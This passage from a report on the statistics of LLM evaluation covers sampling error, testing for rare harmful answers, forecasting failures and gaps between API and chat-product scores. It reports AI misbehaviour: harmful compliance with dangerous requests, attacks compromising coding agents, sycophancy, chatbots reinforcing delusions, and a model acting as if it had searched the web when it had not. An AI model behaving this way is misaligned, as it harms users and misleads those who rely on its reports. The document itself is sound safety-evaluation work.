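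Ten runs reduce the standard error much less if the aim is to measure skill at competition problems in general, because the test has only 30 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, so the total variance of a mark is 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205. The standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs implies that E[p(1 − p)] is about 30 × 0.048² = 0.069, which leaves about 0.136 for Var(p). Ten runs therefore reduce the standard error from 8.3 points to 6.9 for competition problems in general, compared with a reduction from 4.8 to 1.5 for these 30 problems alone.

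In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, one model's scores varied by less than 0.5 points across three seeds at temperature zero, but the paper warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, an easy set raises both scores. Subtracting the scores item by item removes much of this shared error. For models A and D, the variance of the difference is

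(Var(p_A − p_D) + E[p_A(1 − p_A)]/K + E[p_D(1 − p_D)]/K) / N

Suppose model D is an update of model A that is 3 points more likely to be right on every item, so it averages 73%. The gap is the same everywhere, which makes Var(p_A − p_D) zero. The standard error of the difference on 400 items is:

| Method | 1 answer per item | 10 answers per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating the scores as separate | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
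| Pairing by item | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

The 3-point improvement stands out clearly only with both pairing and ten answers. Greedy decoding would show no improvement, because both models would score 75%.

Real models differ less evenly, but pairing and averaging still help a lot. Wang considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. If the evaluator treats the scores as separate, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. As a rule of thumb for one answer per item, Wang suggests that the paired standard error is about the same as one model's standard error.

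With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every true-or-false question. Repeated sampling would eventually reveal the difference, although few users would notice it and a majority vote would bring both models to 100%.

Leaderboards rarely account for any of this. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates these errors from a table of scores. It also reanalyses one public comparison, in which a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant when corrected for the number of comparisons.

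### Items that belong together

The formulas assume that the evaluator picked each item independently. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. If model A's 400 items came from 100 passages with four questions each, and the four marks for each passage always matched, the test would contain only 100 independent results. The standard error with one answer per item would double from 2.3 points to 4.6.

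To correct for this, the evaluator subtracts the overall score from each item's mark and adds up the results within each cluster, such as the questions on one passage. They then square the cluster totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by N. Miller did this for Anthropic models on three tests. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats mathematics problems in several languages. It barely changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

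### Test-retest agreement

Two answers to an item get the same mark if both are right, with probability p², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². The test-retest agreement is the average of p² + (1 − p)² over the items. For model A it is

0.5 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.67

A third of its marks would therefore change between two sampled runs. Model B also averages 70% but has an agreement of only 0.58.

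With K runs and c correct answers on an item, the evaluator can calculate the share of pairs of answers that match:

[c(c − 1) + (K − c)(K − c − 1)] / [K(K − 1)]

Averaging this over the items gives the agreement. An item with four correct answers out of five contributes 12/20 = 0.6. Substituting c/K for p in p² + (1 − p)² gives 0.68, which is too high because it also compares each answer with itself. On model A with five runs, that shortcut would give an agreement of about 0.74.

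Agreement equals 1 − 2E[p(1 − p)], so together with average accuracy it also gives both parts of the variance formula. If two runs average 70% accuracy and agree on 67% of marks, E[p(1 − p)] is 0.33/2 = 0.165, and Var(p) is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.165 = 0.045. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, uses two answers per item to bound how much a majority vote could improve accuracy.

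### Spending a fixed budget

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI bodies, recommends several trials per item, balanced against the budget, but gives no number. The variance formula supplies one. With a budget of B answers in total, the variance is Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/B. The budget fixes the E[p(1 − p)] part, so the best plan is to use as many items as possible. For model A and 2,000 answers:

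| Items | Answers per item | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 50 | 3.5 |

In an MMLU test reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), sending every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used new questions until they ran out and then varied the wording of the prompt. Varying the wording is also useful for predicting how a chat product will perform, since users phrase the same question differently.

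Comparing two versions of one model is different, because they tend to get the same items wrong. By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluation needs about 2,800 items with one answer per item from each model, or about 280 items with ten, to have an 80% chance of detecting model D's 3-point improvement. Both options use the same number of answers, so repeating existing items works as well as finding new ones.

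An evaluator could also sample more answers to the items whose marks vary most, as *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes. For model A, this would mean about four answers to each easy item and six to each of the others. It would reduce the error on the fixed 400 items only from 0.91 to 0.88 points, which is hardly worth the extra work.

For average scores (rare harmful answers need many more samples), a reasonable procedure is:

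1. Sample two answers to each of 100 items and estimate Var(p) and E[p(1 − p)] from the average and the agreement. These estimates are rough, so update them as more results come in.
2. To measure a general skill, use every suitable item available before repeating any.
3. When the items run out, set K to about three times E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p). This brings the standard error within about 15% of the lowest value that repetition can reach. For model A, K is 11 and the standard error is 1.2 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24, K is only 2, and further effort should go into finding more problems.
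4. If new items cost money, set K to the square root of E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p) times the cost of an item divided by the cost of an answer. Suppose an item costs $5 to write and check, and an answer costs 8 cents, about the price of 2,000 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2. For model A, K is then 15. A budget of $2,000 pays for about 320 items and gives a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 points for about 390 items with one answer each.
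5. To compare two versions of a model or prompt, give both the same items, collect about ten answers to each, and calculate the error from the paired differences.

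## Testing for rare and harmful answers

One greedy answer per prompt reveals very little about rare behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.999 and helps with probability 0.001. If greedy decoding selects the refusal, the model passes on every run. It would also pass if it helped in 40% of sampled answers, as long as the refusal's tokens stayed the most likely at each step. A few sampled answers per prompt are often enough to estimate an average score, but they will usually miss an answer with probability 0.001.

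### How many samples it takes to see a rare answer

If a harmful answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the pass@k formula with a harmful answer in place of a correct one.

| Probability of the harmful answer | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
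| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

The true rate of harmful answers can be above zero even if a test finds none. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n samples would contain no harmful answers only 5% of the time, so we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 1,000 samples this gives 0.30%, and 3/n is a good approximation for any large n. A company that saw no harmful answers in 1,000 samples could still get up to about 3,000 in a million similar requests. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, it would get about 1,000.

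To support a claim that harmful answers are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs about three million samples with no harmful answers. At 8 cents an answer, the earlier estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, that costs $240,000, compared with $240 for 3,000 samples. A one-in-a-million rate still matters for a popular product. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with this failure rate and a million requests a day would produce one harmful answer a day on average (though none on about 37% of days).

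A single harmful answer leaves the underlying rate very uncertain. One in 1,000 answers gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.003% to 0.56%. Ten in 10,000 narrows the interval to between 0.05% and 0.18%.

These bounds apply only to the kind of request the tester sampled. Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of requests drawn evenly from a pool of 1,000 prompts. Model E always fails on one prompt and never on the others, while model F has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on every prompt. Running each prompt once is certain to expose E and has a 63% chance of exposing F. Running 100 of the prompts ten times each still has a 63% chance of exposing F, but only a 10% chance of including the prompt E fails on. A greedy run over the whole pool would always expose E but never F.

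To estimate an overall failure rate, it is better to use many different prompts than to repeat one. Repeating a prompt thousands of times makes sense when that prompt matters in itself, for example when it is a message from someone in a mental health crisis.

### Greedy answers compared with 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues asked five small open models 313 questions from StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at T = 1 to each question, and used an automated judge to decide which answers were harmful.

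| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test missed nearly all the questions that could produce a harmful answer. But the last column counts a question even if only one answer in 10,000 was harmful, so it doesn't measure how often users would get a harmful answer.

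Marking errors could also inflate the result, but they probably don't explain most of it. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, count 63% of safe questions as harmful. However, the judge actually used flagged only 17.9% of questions for Olmo-3-7B, so if its errors were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers.

Rewording a question often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of the 25 versions. Sampling 3,000 answers to a single wording and finding none harmful would have given false reassurance about that question.

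Testers who have the model's weights can use methods that need fewer samples than brute-force sampling. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They drew the samples from a related model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected the estimates for the difference between the two models.

If the unwanted output is one specific text, such as a page of a copyrighted novel, the tester can calculate its probability without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that this takes less computation than generating the text, and warns that greedy decoding can miss memorised passages. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, and the model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.99 each. It gives the remaining token 0.40 and a different token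 0.50 at the same position. Sampling at T = 1 would reproduce the passage 24% of the time, but greedy decoding never would, because it would choose the more probable token at that position.

### Whether refusals stay the same

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each answer as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, the 20 answers received more than one label for 18% to 28% of prompts. The table shows this share when only the five answers at a single temperature are compared.

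| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Many of these changes are less alarming than a switch from refusing to helping. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts whose label changed across the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by topic, affecting 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright but none of the 15 about self-harm.

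More variation didn't mean more harm, either. The share of answers that fully complied was lowest (3.0%) at T = 1. Larsen suggests that the models may have been less coherent at that temperature.

Larsen also reports that for Llama, a single greedy answer matches the "ground truth" on 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% for a single answer at T = 1, and concludes that one sample is enough with greedy decoding. But the ground truth here is the most common label among five answers at the same temperature, so the 98.7% means that repeated greedy answers usually get the same label. A prompt that produced three refusals and two harmful answers would count as a refusal, which makes this the wrong measure for finding rare failures.

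Repeating a greedy run turns up some extra failures because rounding effects make hosted models vary at temperature zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o and three open models on 90 safety prompts at temperature zero, first with three answers per prompt and then with 100. For all four models, fewer prompts had no failures after 100 answers than after three.

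That is what we should expect, since every extra answer is another chance to fail. Small samples still give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, although *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes from a similar experiment that they underestimate it. If a model fails 1% of the time, 97% of testers who sample three answers will see no failures, so most testers will underestimate the rate. But the other 3% will see a failure rate of at least 33%, and the average over all testers is still 1%.

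Total scores can stay fairly steady even when individual verdicts change, as they do on accuracy tests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between greedy runs, but the changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

Sampling the same case again finds fewer new failures when cases differ greatly in difficulty. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that attacks compromised the agents in 46.0% of cases with one run and in 55.0% at least once in four runs. If attacks had a 46% chance of succeeding in every case, four runs would have raised the figure to 91%. For most cases, the attack must therefore succeed almost every time or almost never, so one run is enough to find most of the vulnerable ones.

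### When marking errors outnumber harmful answers

When harmful answers are rare, even a judge with a low error rate can flag more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 200. In 10,000 answers, it would flag up to 10 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones. Errors on this scale are realistic, since Larsen's judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical answers from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5.

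Reading every flagged answer by hand catches the judge's false positives, and it takes little work because few answers are flagged. Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to find. If the judge detects only 80% of harmful answers, a run of 1,000 answers with none flagged gives an upper bound on the harmful-answer rate of about 0.37% instead of 0.30%.

The definition of failure can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. Broadwater found that at temperature zero, 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers were harmful, but 7.8% were failures if gibberish and answers that should have been refusals also counted. For Gemma 3N, the figures were 5.4% and 19.5%. Gemma's failure rate was 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS under this broader definition, but 11 times when Broadwater left out gibberish.

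The same difficulty affects tests of excessive caution. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated harmless requests that models had refused once. For one model, the share of refusals counted as changeable ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how the researchers treated answers that two judges disagreed on.

### The safety experiments in *Stochastic CHAOS*

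Joshi and colleagues argue that safety tests using greedy decoding create an "illusion of robustness" that grows as models become more capable. They compare the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer under greedy decoding with the share that get at least one harmful answer in eight samples.

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of eight harmful | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
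| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13% | 40% | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 |

Repeated sampling can find rare harmful answers that a greedy test misses, and this doesn't depend on this data. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, it has about a 15% chance of producing at least one in 16 tries.

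The claim about capability is much weaker. The difference is almost the same, 25 to 27 points, for the last five models. Joshi and colleagues' "illusion index" rises because it divides this difference by the eight-sample figure, which is lower for the stronger models. A greedy test does miss a larger share of those models' risk, but they are also safer by both measures. It would have ranked all seven models in the same order as the eight-sample test.

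The comparison also gives sampling eight chances to produce a harmful answer and greedy decoding only one. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the average chance that a single sampled answer is harmful could be as low as 3.5% (28% divided by eight), barely above the greedy figure. For Llama it could be 4%, below the greedy figure. A user who asks once might therefore face about the same risk as in the greedy test, but the risk is much higher for a user who keeps pressing "regenerate".

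The table's figures are somewhat doubtful. They come from "our simulations", according to its caption, and the caption of a chart in the same section gives 10–30% for many models after 16 or 32 samples, lower than most of the table's figures for eight samples. Angell and colleagues' results are better evidence that greedy tests miss harmful answers.

The best reply to Joshi and colleagues, which they accept themselves, is that developers need repeatable runs to trace faults and compare versions. This need is greater when failures are rare. Suppose a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine once in 1,000 requests. An engineer trying to find which document or instruction caused that answer would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to see it again by sampling. If the server uses batch-invariant kernels and the seed was recorded, the engineer can reproduce the answer in one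 attempt.

Developers still need to sample answers to check the repair. A new prompt changes the token probabilities, so the old seed may now produce a safe answer even if the failure rate hasn't changed. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples with no failures. Showing that one version fails half as often as another takes far more. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, a developer needs about 47,000 answers from each version.

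### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for predicting failures in a deployment much larger than the test. It relies on the fact that even a prompt with no observed failures has some probability of failure. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of test prompts from the same source as the deployment's prompts, and estimate each one's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour.
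2. Take the ten highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to them. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the curve is −ln Q(n) = C/n^a, where C and a come from the fit.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Under this formula, −ln Q shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of failure and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third gives 3.07, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have about a 4.6% chance of failure. For the worst in 100,000, the forecast is about 13%.

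Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This bias is useful for safety work because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

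Most of these tests measured the probability of one specified sentence, because that takes little computation. This misses every other way to phrase a harmful answer, but Angell and colleagues' estimates don't have this limitation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 sampled answers per prompt and a keyword check for useful instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, but sampling answers costs much more. Collecting 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts at 8 cents an answer would cost $8,000.

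The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who change tactics break this assumption, and so do ordinary users who find new uses for a model. The fit also uses only ten values, so one unusual prompt can shift the forecast. Jones and colleagues didn't try the method on deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test set, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion goes far beyond their evidence.

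OpenAI has since compared a different kind of forecast with real ChatGPT traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used the failure rate in these replies as the forecast, without extrapolating. Most forecasts for GPT-5-series models were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times lower than the actual rate of 35.2.

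Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 weren't better than assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

Simulated conversations, like any other sample, can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, the same as for finding a 1 in 1,000 answer with 100 samples.

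### Testing at a higher temperature than the product

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and report failures that users would almost never see. Suppose a single token decides whether a model refuses or helps, and the harmful option has probability 0.001 at T = 1. A million requests at that temperature would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. If the product runs at T = 0.5, the same number of requests would produce about one. With top-p at 0.95, they would produce none.

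Larsen turned off top-p and top-k, so the instability reported at T = 1 is probably greater than in a product that uses them. Searching for the worst possible prompt has a similar drawback because, as Jones and colleagues point out, it can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice.

Broadwater treats T = 1 as a stress setting, not as typical of deployed systems. That is too sweeping now that several Gemini models run at a fixed temperature of 1.0. Testing those models at 0.7, even if the API allowed it, would not match how they are deployed.

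A higher temperature does not always give a worst-case estimate. In Broadwater's test, GPT-OSS-20B failed on about 8% of answers at temperature zero and only about 3% at 0.8. Most of the failures at zero were gibberish, so the model may have been getting stuck in the repetition that greedy decoding encourages. If a test at one temperature uncovers a failure, the tester should resample the prompt at the product's own settings before estimating how many users it would affect.

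## Running the same questions through the API and the chat product

The most direct way to find out whether an API score applies to a chat product is to ask both the same questions. At least six research groups published such comparisons in 2026. They usually found differences, but they disagree about whether the API or the chat product gives better or safer answers. The best available evidence suggests that temperature is not the main cause of the differences.

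### A procedure worth copying

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of accuracy. Between March and May 2026 they tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. They sent each system 1,458 prompts five times through the API and five times through the chat product. The prompts came from nine tests. Six were older tests of knowledge and reasoning, which supplied 858 questions. The other three were BBQ (social bias), AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) and AITA (siding with the user in moral disputes).

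A program typed each prompt into the product's chat box, waited for the reply to finish and saved the page. It typed instead of pasting because one product turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.

| What the researchers did | What this rules out | What could still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched each product to the closest API model | Comparing models that are known to be different | The exact snapshot behind each name |
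| Sent identical plain text | Differences in wording | Hidden instructions that the product adds |
| Used a new browser profile for each run and a new chat for each question, with memory off | Influence from earlier conversations | Other signals from the account or browser |
| Kept to one network, and to one subscription plan per company | Differences between plans | Undisclosed routing and product experiments |
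| Turned tools off in ChatGPT and Claude, and asked Gemini not to search | Answers that ChatGPT or Claude found on the web | Whether Gemini always complied |
| Submitted each question by both routes within seconds | A model update between the two tests | Separate servers with different batching |
| Converted replies to plain text and marked them all the same way | Formatting that confuses the marking script | Filtering before the reply reaches the screen |
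| Ran everything five times | Mistaking one odd run for a real gap | Anything that affects all five runs |

The paper's methods section describes a fresh chat for every question, but according to an appendix, the researchers asked the 200 BBQ questions in one session, so later questions came with conversation history. This probably made little difference. When they repeated BBQ with a fresh chat for each question, Claude Haiku scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and ChatGPT Instant 93.7% instead of 93.9%.

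For most tests, GPT-4o mini extracted the answer from each reply. The lead author checked 1,280 results, nearly all of them replies marked wrong or unusable, and agreed with the automated grading on 98.7% of them. The scores leave out refusals and "I don't know" answers, so a product that declined more of the hard questions could score higher.

Testing a product this way is slow. The researchers sent at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a company's limit. At that rate, collecting the 7,290 answers for one product takes about six days of continuous running. The companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use.

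### How far apart the scores were

On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the chat product (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. API answers were also more consistent, with test-retest agreement of 96.9%, compared with 94.8% for the chat product.

The seven systems and nine tests make 63 combinations. The API did better than the chat product in 52 of them, significantly so in 40. The product did better in seven, significantly so in two, and the other four were tied.

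| System and test | API | Chat product | API minus product (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AITA | 72.6% | 44.2% | 28.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 75.0% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8% | 66.8% | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ARC | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, BBQ | 91.5% | 93.9% | −2.5 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 91.3% | −3.1 |

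A few large gaps pull the average up. The median gap is 1.8 points, and without AITA the average falls to 2.3.

AITA uses posts from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post has a rewritten version in which the poster is the one at fault. A model fails the pair if it sides with the poster both times. Six of the seven products failed more pairs than their APIs did, so those six were more sycophantic on this measure. The measure is imperfect because a model that blamed every poster would pass every pair.

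The 19-point gap on WinoGrande, a two-option test of which noun fits a blank, may have a different kind of cause. Its standard error over five runs was 4.9 points, so its standard deviation between runs was about 11 points (4.9 × √5). Random variation in the answers to 133 questions would produce only about 3 points. Some runs probably went much worse than others, perhaps because of a particular account or server. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between accounts, but they used BBQ for this check and left out GPT 5.4 Thinking.

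The researchers write that switching from the API to the product can lower scores as much as "downgrading a full model version", but their own figures don't support this. With reasoning off, GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher than the newer GPT 5.4 on eight of the nine tests and averaged 86.0% against 84.7%, so going back a version would have raised most scores. The 4.5 points that they compare with the gap is the average size of the changes between versions, counting increases and decreases alike.

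The API rankings carried over only partly to the products. The correlation between the order of the seven systems in the API and in the products averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores were between about 92% and 96%. The order of systems a point apart would also differ between two sets of API runs, so a correlation below 1 isn't entirely due to the products.

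### Whether temperature explains the gap

The 3.4-point gap between the API and product answers probably didn't come from comparing greedy decoding (temperature zero) with sampling. Wang and colleagues give no temperature for their main API runs, but their appendix describes other settings as moving away from "the default configuration". The main runs therefore probably used each company's default temperature, which is usually well above zero.

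The products might still use a different temperature from the API default. To see how much this could matter, the researchers ran BBQ and HellaSwag through the API at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 and top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95, with three runs of each. They tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy did not change significantly for any of the eight combinations of model and test. The largest difference between any two settings was 1.6 points and the average was 0.9. The average gap between API and product for the same models and tests was 2.4 points.

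This is decent evidence that temperature doesn't explain the gap on short multiple-choice questions. It leaves open what happens elsewhere:

- Both tests ask for a single letter, whereas Song and colleagues' largest differences were on programs.
- The largest gaps between API and product were on AITA and WinoGrande, which the researchers left out of this experiment.
- Reasoning was off. GPT 5.4 scored 86% to 87% on HellaSwag in this experiment but 94.6% in the main comparison, so the two didn't test quite the same system.
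- HellaSwag had only 93 questions. With three runs of each setting, a real change of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight combinations. GPT 5.4's score on HellaSwag rose from 92.1% at low effort to 94.4% at high.

Another group did compare an API at temperature zero with chat products. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about "ethnic genetic interests", from 0 to 100. Mainstream biology rejects the claim. These are some of their results from February 2026:

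| Model | API at temperature zero: average (range) | Chat product: average (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 (always 20) | 20.6 (15–25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 (always 15) | 17.0 (12–23) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 (always 30) | 36.7 (20–50) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 (always 15) | 35.7 (15–60) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 (70–80) | 5.5 (0–42) |

GPT-5.2 and Claude had similar averages in the API and the chat product, but their API results did not vary. We would expect this if temperature were the only difference.

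Gemini 3 Pro's results are harder to interpret. If 15 is its most likely answer and the alternatives are all higher, sampling alone would raise the average. The product's instructions could also have raised it. Repeating the API test at the default temperature would have helped separate these explanations. Temperature is unlikely to explain Grok's results, because the API's usual answer of 75 is far outside the product's range of answers.

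The temperature setting may not have worked for every model. Scarso and colleagues list GPT-5.2 Chat among their temperature-zero runs, but its ratings still ranged from 20 to 30. A later study, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), lists temperature zero as unavailable for what appears to be the same model.

### Whether hidden instructions explain it

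People have circulated what appear to be copies of several chat products' system prompts. Wang and colleagues added these copies to their API requests for five of the seven systems. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, so adding them tests the general effect of such instructions more than it recreates the products.

Adding the prompts lowered test-retest agreement in the API from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the products' 94.8%. The remaining difference wasn't significant. This suggests that long instructions can make answers less consistent even when the temperature stays the same.

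Wang and colleagues conclude that the prompts didn't close the accuracy gap between the API and the chat products, which they say averaged 6.5 points before and 6.4 after. The 45 pairs of scores in their appendix give average gaps of 3.8 and 4.2 points, perhaps because the main text calculates the average differently. By either calculation, the API with the prompts was no better at predicting a given product's score on a given test.

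But the prompts did remove most of the API's overall lead. Counting gaps in the chat product's favor as negative, the API led by an average of 3.4 points without the prompts and 0.5 with them. Part of this drop comes from one extreme result. GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score through the API fell from 88.3% to 63.0% with the prompt, while the chat product scored 91.3%. Without that result, the API's lead still shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.1.

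The effects on AITA show why the prompts can reduce the average gap and still predict badly:

| System | API | API with copied prompt | Chat product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

The copied prompt moves GPT 5.4 Thinking's API score all the way to the product's score and slightly past it, but moves Claude Opus's score away from the product's. On WinoGrande, however, it lowers GPT 5.4 Thinking's score only from 94.0% to 92.6%, while the product scores 75.0%. An evaluator could reasonably add a copied prompt to see how sensitive a score is to such instructions, but shouldn't present the result as the product's score.

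### Long conversations about delusions

One-letter answers are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had the language model Kimi K2 play a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or explored odd scientific ideas. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, 14 with each model through the API and 14 with each in the chat product. For the product conversations, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

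Two assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply, with the standard error across 14 conversations in brackets.

| Chatbot | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
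| ChatGPT-4o, product | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, product | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

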